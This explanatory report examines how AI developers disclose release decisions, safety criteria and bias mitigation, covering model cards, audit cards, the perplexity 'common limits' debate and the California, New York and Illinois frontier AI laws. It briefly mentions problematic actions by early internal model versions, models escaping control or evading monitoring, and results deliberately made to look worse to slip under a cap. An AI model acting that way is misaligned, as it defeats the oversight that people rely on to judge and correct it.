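# Transparency of AI Release Decisions: Disclosure of Safety Criteria and Documentation of Bias Mitigation

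## Release decisions and the documents that describe them

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI model available and, if so, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Large language models raise the most questions. They learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, build the most capable ones. The company that built a model usually also judges whether it is fit for release, and outsiders depend on what the company publishes to learn how it decided.

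Many of their questions are about safety: whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could do damage on its own. A developer's safety criteria are the conditions it says a model must meet on these points before release. Many other questions are about bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model portrays, serves or judges groups of people or political views. Bias mitigation is any change to data, training, instructions or filters meant to reduce those differences.

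### From internal use to open weights

Release is seldom a single event. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access. At the closed end nobody outside the developer can use the system, and perhaps nobody outside knows that it exists; at the open end anyone can download the model together with its training data and code. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders examine a model and leaves the developer with less control over its use. A single model may pass through several levels, and for today's large models the steps look roughly like this:

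| Stage | What the developer still decides | Who outside can see the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Which staff may use it, for what work, under what monitoring | Normally nobody |
| Outside testing | Which testers, for how long, with or without safeguards, and what they may publish | The chosen testers |
| Limited access | Which partners or customers qualify, and for what purposes | Those partners |
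| General availability | Filters, usage rules, price, and whether to withdraw the model | Anyone can try it, but only through the developer's service |
| Open weights | The licence, and little else once copies circulate | Anyone can run it, examine it and alter it |

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training; whoever has them has the model.

Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A capable model running on its developer's own computers can already do harm, though this stage is easy to overlook because nothing is on sale yet. Anthropic took this risk seriously with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before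 letting staff use it widely, the first time the company had held such a review. Staff had access from February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic published the system card, which describes some problematic actions taken by early internal versions.

Outsiders rarely see this stage while it lasts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one exception, a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI.

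Outside testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods mentioned in system cards and testers' reports. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. It delivered preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7, which left little time for a finding to change the launch. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 the following spring. These figures are for single testers with different tasks, so they do not show a trend. Testers also depend on the developer's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly to avoid suspicion that testers keep quiet about unflattering results in order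 to be invited back.

Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos Preview, offering it to organisations that maintain important software and restricting them to cybersecurity work. In June 2026 it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available to a small group of partners. When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers could detect the request and pass it to a weaker model. A company therefore releases a model plus a set of safeguards, and two customers may have quite different products with the same weights. Test results mean little unless the developer says which configuration it tested.

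A developer can also withdraw a model after release if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government had lifted the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then added a classifier against the technique that prompted the order.

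Nobody can recall open weights in this way. When Stability AI launched the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it planned to offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. People who download a model can remove its filters, and they may still know little about how it was made, since many developers publish the weights but not the training data.

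### The documents, in the order they arose

The oldest of the documents is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators tell potential users why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers because answering them should also make the creators think. Gebru and colleagues note that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

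Model cards applied the same idea to trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a one- to two-page record for prospective users of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

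The proposal centers on breaking down a model's results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women, but the women it hired were White secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers. Similarly, a model's average accuracy for women and its average accuracy for Black people can hide poor accuracy for Black women. The model card therefore began as a document about bias and suitability, and none of its nine sections covers the developer's reasons for releasing the model.

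When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019, it withheld the larger versions and explained that it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate online abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size), in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It staged the release to gain time to study risks on smaller models before releasing larger ones. Four partner institutions also worked on GPT-2. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied how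 extremists might use the model, the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output, and the University of Oregon studied its biases.

System cards came next. OpenAI published a well-known one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards of a model as the developer deploys it, including its filters. System cards are much longer than model cards, and the one for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long.

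A safety framework is a standing policy, not a report on one model. It states which dangerous abilities the developer will watch for, the level of each (the capability threshold) that requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and usually who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI published such policies in 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. The promises were voluntary, but lawmakers have since made parts of them compulsory for some developers.

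### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" in these documents can mean several things, and a test for one says little about the others.

Stereotyped or demeaning portrayal occurs in what a model writes or draws about people. Gebru and colleagues cite an early example from software that represented English words as lists of numbers so that it could calculate with their meanings. The software completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", an association it had learned from news articles.

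Unequal performance means that a system works worse for some people than for others, regardless of how its output describes them. Gebru and colleagues describe three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can be highly accurate on average and still fail particular groups systematically. How to measure this failure is disputed. Statistical parity requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that the rates of correct and mistaken approvals be the same for each group. In lending, this means that approval rates must match across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.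 Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30 of 100 in another. A lender who predicts repayment perfectly and approves only those who would repay will approve 60% of one group and 30% of the other, which satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's report of "no bias" unless the developer names the measure it used.

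Political slant is a model's tendency to favour one side's views, argue one side's case better, or refuse requests from one side more often. In its system cards, Anthropic reports political slant separately from the results of a standard test of social stereotypes. The stage of release affects how much attention either gets. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic moved its bias results to an appendix because it considered them less important for a model with few users.

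### Where mitigation can happen

Suppose that when parents ask a chatbot for a bedtime story about a doctor and a nurse, it nearly always makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. The developer could intervene at four points.

A developer could change the training data by adding stories with other casts or reducing the share that repeat the pattern. After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, and the people who rate stories could favour a mix of characters. A quicker option is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, telling it to vary the characters' sex unless the user has specified it. The developer could also use an output filter, a separate program that checks a finished answer before the user sees it. A filter could stop a story that ridicules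 nurses, but it could do little about the casting, because no single story about a male doctor is wrong and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

Outsiders cannot directly see changes to data and training, so they must rely on the developer to describe them. System prompts are easier to inspect when developers publish them. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a Claude system prompt that addresses political slant with an instruction to describe political topics fairly and accurately and leave out personal opinions.

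The point at which a developer intervenes also determines which users the mitigation reaches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. By the same logic, a bias score from the chat service may not hold for a business that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions. When weights are released openly, users get only the mitigations made through data and training, without the system prompt or the filter. A determined user can undo some of those mitigations with further training.

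### Criterion, evidence and reasoning

A developer can disclose any one of these without the others: a criterion, the evidence, or the reasoning that connects them to its decision.

The criterion is the condition for release, for example that the company will not release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The evidence is what the tests found. Suppose novices with the model completed 40% of the steps in a laboratory procedure, and novices with a search engine completed 25%. Deciding whether to release the model also takes reasoning, an argument about whether 15 percentage points amount to substantial help, whether the test resembles the real danger closely enough, and whether the residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place) is tolerable. For bias, the corresponding questions are what result would have held the model back,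 what result the model got, and why the developer found the remaining bias acceptable.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies each year on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has separate indicators for risk thresholds and risk evaluation. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered how developers make release decisions. The 2025 edition has an indicator for the stages of a release, but none described as covering how release decisions are made.

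OpenAI disclosed its criterion, evidence and reasoning for releasing GPT-2 in uneven detail. The criterion was loose. OpenAI wanted to release systems with wide benefits and "low misuse potential", but did not define how much misuse would be too much. It gave more detail about its evidence. Staff who monitored online forums found people discussing misuse of the model but no clear sharing of malicious code, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. They also explained the reasoning explicitly enough for readers to dispute it, citing the benefits already visible, the scarcity of misuse, and the ability of others to replicate the model whether or not OpenAI published it. But if withholding the model could not keep it from capable attackers, serious misuse would have been a weaker reason to withhold it, and the months of monitoring mattered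 less to the final decision than they seem to have.

Anthropic had a published safety framework and detailed test results for Mythos Preview, and it judged the catastrophic risks covered by the framework to be low. Someone with only the framework and test results would have expected a general release. Anthropic withheld the model because the skills that help defenders find software flaws would also help attackers. It says in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not stem from the framework's requirements.

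## What a disclosure rule could ask for, and the arguments over it

No law required OpenAI to explain its release of GPT-2 in 2019, so the company chose how much to say about its criterion, evidence and reasoning. Lawmakers who want developers to disclose more must decide what to require, which depends on how they expect disclosure to change a developer's conduct.

### How disclosure could change conduct

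Once a company has publicly announced a condition for release, its staff, customers and critics can hold later releases to it. This works only if the company sets the condition before seeing the test results, the wording is precise enough for a release to violate it, and someone can impose consequences for a breach. A company can also quietly rewrite the condition, so some people have proposed requiring companies to list every change to their safety frameworks. The staff most likely to notice a breach may have little protection if they report it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that many whistleblower laws cover only violations of the law, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any.

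Disclosure could also inform buyers and regulators. Before signing a contract, a hospital choosing between two models needs documents that cover the same points and that its staff can follow. Regulators need the same things, and enough staff to read the documents. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards* and concluded that evaluation reports currently serve other evaluators more than policymakers, who lack the time and technical background to read them closely.

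Outsiders can use a disclosure to check a developer's claims if they have access to the model and permission to test it. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection for good-faith testing.

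Finally, disclosure could give lawmakers evidence, but only if developers report unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, in a form that stays consistent from year to year. The California report cites the oil industry as a warning: ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The case shows that a company may know more than it admits, but not that a disclosure law would have brought the forecasts out. In the similar case of tobacco, it took lawsuits to reveal what the companies knew.

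### What one disclosure could contain

A developer could publish at least eight things about a single release decision, and they are useful to different people. The work of writing them down is rarely the main drawback of publishing them.

| Item | Who could use it | What it would cost to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before testing | Staff, journalists and regulators comparing the decision with the promise | Little money, but the developer loses room to change its mind |
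| Tests run and not reported | Researchers and regulators judging whether the published results are a fair sample | A complete log from the start, and some embarrassment |
| Model version tested, with its settings | Testers repeating a result, and customers checking that it applies to their product | Almost nothing |
| Who decided | Regulators, courts and the company's board | Little, though it exposes individuals to pressure |
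| Dissent | Regulators, the board and later investigators | Staff may stop putting objections in writing |
| Safeguards and how often they fail | Businesses building on the model, and outside testers | Fine detail can help attackers |
| Residual risk | Buyers, insurers and regulators | Legal exposure, because the developer admits to a known danger |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Customers who depend on the model, and regulators | Some customers may hesitate to rely on it |

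Unreported tests are easy to overlook, and they can make a disclosure misleading even if everything in it is true. Suppose an unsafe model has a 25% chance of passing a noisy safety test. If a developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only the best result, the chance that it can report a pass rises to about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). Readers can correct for this only if they know the developer ran five tests.

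Selective reporting is just as easy with bias. Equalized odds and statistical parity can conflict, so a developer that calculates both can publish whichever looks better. A useful bias criterion would therefore be set before testing and specify the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap between them.

Dissent is a harder case. An investigator would learn a great deal from knowing that the head of biosecurity objected to a launch. But employees who expect their objections to be published will probably raise them only in private conversation, leaving no record. Of the eight items, dissent has the strongest case for confidential treatment.

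### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators attach an "audit card" to their results, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. The card covers six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date;
- how they did it, and why the test is a good stand-in for the real concern;
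- what access and resources they had, including time, computing power and funding, and whether the safeguards were on;
- the integrity of the process, meaning how the developer selected the auditors and who paid them;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can submit corrections.

Throughout, the auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. These details can change what a result means. For example, a finding that testers got no useful help from a model in growing a pathogen is much more reassuring if the testers were virologists with six weeks and a model without filters than if they were generalists with two days and a model that kept refusing their requests.

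Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already reported. Each component got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive, and the average was 0.86. Scores were fairly high for what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but low for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). No report specified what would make its findings obsolete. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only two called for reporting on auditors' access. The sample is small and now rather old. The scores also measure how thorough the reporting was, not how good the testing was, so a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would get full marks for review.

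An audit card also covers only the evaluation. It can show that a test was weak, but it has no field for who decided to release the model anyway, or why.

Another problem is that evaluation results are scattered across leaderboards, model cards and company blogs. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public platform that gathers these results and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a headline score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, might be the accuracy on the advanced problems in a 500-question version. The platform also shows whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while policymakers get a plain-language summary.

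The platform covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Some of this gap may come from the leaderboards and databases that supplied the results, since a developer could have given the settings in an appendix elsewhere. That explanation is less convincing for the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, where developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold about half the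 time.

Such a system could reveal tests that a developer ran and kept quiet only with the developer's help. The framework behind the cards includes preregistration, or filing a public plan before testing starts, and readers could use the plan to look for results that never appeared. The platform has a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. Otherwise the platform relies on what people have already published, so it has no record of private tests. It also depends on developers to identify pre-release versions. It can match "gpt-4" with "gpt-4-0613", but it cannot recover the name of an internal version if the developer gave only the product's name.

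### "Trust but verify"

The California report began after September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, and asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their group took no position on any particular bill. Its "trust but verify" approach starts with what developers say, because they know most about their models, and adds ways for others to check whether it is true.

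Bommasani and colleagues say developers should publish more about five subjects: how they acquire data, manage risks, protect unreleased weights and test before deployment, and how people use their models afterwards. On risk management, they want developers to disclose the safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, which comes close to disclosing the reasoning behind a release. On testing, they want readers to know how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could disclose. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers earned on average only 47% of the available points for disclosing risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

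To help with verification, the rule would give independent evaluators legal protection. It might also protect whistleblowers who report serious risks in good faith, even where no law has been broken. Developers would have to report harmful incidents after release, and users could report them voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of reportable harms, because systems in other industries that required too much reporting have buried important reports among trivial ones.

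They expect this to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because everyone can see who falls behind. They argue for this mainly by analogy with other industries. Such a race depends on customers, investors or regulators caring enough about the differences to act on them, and a customer who mainly wants a cheap and capable model may not.

### Objections and replies

Disclosure can help attackers, because a precise account of a filter can show them what it misses. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this problem for child sexual abuse material, where offenders work together to get round safeguards and developers typically publish only high-level descriptions of them. Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers can describe general risks openly, especially those already demonstrated in other models, and withhold a specific vulnerability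 until the people able to fix it have been notified. They add that systems that rely on keeping their workings secret have a poor record in computer security.

That reply works for most of the eight items. An attacker gains nothing from the name of the executive who approved a launch, and very little from a bias score. The reply is weakest for the details of safeguards, as the abuse case shows. In the United States it is illegal to generate such material even as a test, so outsiders must rely on the developer's description, and a full description would be dangerous. Kale and colleagues want governments to create secure ways for vetted institutions to do the testing, which would allow developers' claims to be checked without publishing the details.

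Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Test results can reveal what a model will soon be able to do, and an account of its training can save a rival months of work. Bommasani and colleagues answer that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that the government can receive the rest in confidence if it keeps the information secure. But the developer usually decides what counts as secret, so a rule that allows redactions needs to give someone else the power to check what was removed. Otherwise, developers will use the exception to withhold more.

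Disclosure may be too much work for a small developer. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to its system cards, whereas a start-up might have to take its only safety researcher off testing. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, which is plausible for a large laboratory but less so for a firm of ten people. Legislators can exempt small firms with a threshold; SB 1047, for example, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But thresholds based on training cost suit catastrophic risks better than bias, since a cheap model that screens job applicants can treat thousands of them unfairly. They also don't help small auditors, who, Staufer and colleagues concede, may have less time for the audit if they must write longer reports.

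Disclosure rules also face a constitutional objection in the United States, because they compel companies to speak. According to the California report, courts are more likely to uphold such rules when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The version tested and the number of tests fit that description, but a statement that the residual risk is acceptable is a judgement, and the choice of a bias measure is partly one too. The information that would reveal most about a decision may therefore be the hardest to require.

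A more cynical complaint is that companies will write the documents for show. A developer could decide to launch for commercial reasons, then have its staff assemble 200 pages of tests that support the decision. Critics call this transparency washing, and a rule that rewards volume would encourage it. Bommasani and colleagues respond that publication lets journalists, researchers and campaigners join governments in finding the gaps, and that lawmakers should plan how they will use what they receive. Setting the criteria before testing would help more than either, because it is harder for a company to tailor criteria to the decision it wants before it knows the results.

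In their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that the ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see into a system will understand it, and that people who understand it will be able to control it. Both assumptions can fail. A reader could have every weight in a language model and still be unable to say why it gave an answer, and a customer who understands a risk may have no other supplier. Disclosure can also conceal important information if a company releases so much that readers miss it. Staufer and colleagues cite the article for the related point that selective or obscure reporting can make even a sound evaluation misleading.

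No list of items fully answers Ananny and Crawford's objection. Audit cards help readers understand results by supplying context, and the California proposals give outsiders some power to test and to complain, but neither lets anyone stop a release. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of the objection, describing transparency as a means to accountability that often falls short on its own. Still, the objection is weaker against disclosing a decision than against disclosing a model's inner workings. Readers don't need to understand a neural network to see that a company set a limit of 20% and released a model that scored 30%.

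### Publishing or reporting in confidence

Several of these replies rely on the same compromise, in which the developer tells a regulator what it will not tell the public. In aviation, NASA already collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US regulator. The companies that made AI safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 also agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detail than they publish.

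A regulator bound to secrecy can compare developers, demand missing results and learn about dissent without exposing the dissenter. But if only the regulator sees the disclosures, buyers learn nothing, outside researchers have no claims to test, and a company that breaks its promise suffers no damage to its reputation. The rule's effect then depends entirely on the regulator's skill and willingness to act. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, and governments have limited resources. They cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on handling mandatory incident reports. Governments can also be secretive. The US did not explain its order against Fable 5, so the public could not judge whether the order was reasonable.

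A sensible rule would separate what developers publish from what they report in confidence. They could publish the criteria, the version tested, the number of tests, the decision-maker's role, the residual risk and the conditions for withdrawal. They could report dissent and the exact weaknesses of safeguards in confidence, and publish a note of what they had withheld and who had received it, so that readers would at least know where the gaps were.

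### Perplexity as a common yardstick

All of these proposals produce long documents that are hard to compare. OpenAI suggested a much simpler disclosure, a single perplexity number that every developer could publish. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal figures on November 22 and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

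Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. Developers calculate this for a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text.

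Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

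Average loss per token is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how a model splits text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), published the same day as Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 400, but one splits the page into 400 tokens and the other into 500. Their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model looks more advanced only because it uses more tokens. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to score their models on the same text, which would have to be text that none of them had used in training.

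A more serious difficulty is that much of a model's ability comes later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but noted that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only this number would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

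Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which praised OpenAI for sharing the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability, while GPT-4.5 had both a lower loss than o3 and a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Kaplan also warned that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, which a cap would give it a reason to do. A cap on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers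 more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance scores.

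The exchange does offer some support for a race to the top. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but published them anyway, and Anthropic responded with its own curve twelve days later. Both companies disclosed without waiting for a law, though the example covers only one number and two companies.

A disclosure rule could set a perplexity level at which developers owe the public a fuller account, if they measured perplexity on the same text and an outsider checked the result. Perplexity could not be used to determine whether a model should be released. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so they would have the same perplexity, but Anthropic released only one of them to everyone. Perplexity also would not show whether a model treats people fairly.

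## What frontier AI laws require developers to disclose

California became the first US state to write "trust but verify" into law when Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The act's opening findings endorse the principles of the California report. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the act's text with one very close to California's. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws regulating AI developers. Europe has its own rules, which a voluntary code of practice explains in detail.

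These laws address catastrophic risk, not bias. The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a model that rejected thousands of qualified job applicants because of their sex. Other European and American rules deal with bias in particular uses, such as hiring.

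### Which developers the state laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figure.

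Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the clause that sets the main penalties covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore face no fine under that clause for failing to publish its basic report.

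| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for explaining a material change to the framework | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
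| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

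If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself. New York requires developers to describe all this "in detail", a phrase missing from the California act. No state sets the thresholds or requires a developer to name a test result that would stop a release.

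The duty to follow the framework matters more than the list of subjects. If a large developer's framework says it will not release a model above a certain threshold, releasing such a model is now illegal in California. This partly solves the whistleblower problem that Bommasani and colleagues described, in which a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the act, including a failure to follow the framework.

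It also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A promise not to release a model if novices complete more than 20% of a dangerous procedure is much easier to break than a promise to "carefully consider" the results. New York's demand for detail discourages such vagueness. Its new office may also consider requiring further reports or publications, so it could eventually ask for more precise commitments.

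A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The acts do not require the developer to keep the old version online or mark what changed. Researchers who track these documents have begun to measure whether the publication rule works.

The transparency report is due on or before the day of release. It lists the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

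The acts require only a small part of what a developer could disclose about a release decision. Developers do not have to disclose the number of tests run, the exact version tested, how often safeguards fail, who approved the release, who objected, or what would make the company withdraw the model. Nor must they explain why they consider the residual risk acceptable. A developer could report in its summary that a model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons without giving the model's score, and it would be hard to show that this broke the law.

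The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. A release to a few chosen customers counts, but internal use and giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing do not. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The acts exempt these summaries and the critical incident reports from public records requests. The public gets an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California must produce its first report from January 1, 2027, New York from January 1, 2028, and Illinois by January 1, 2029.

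Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The rule is reasonable, but neither California nor New York assigns anyone to compare the published version with the full one, so an unjustified redaction would probably be discovered only through a whistleblower or an investigation.

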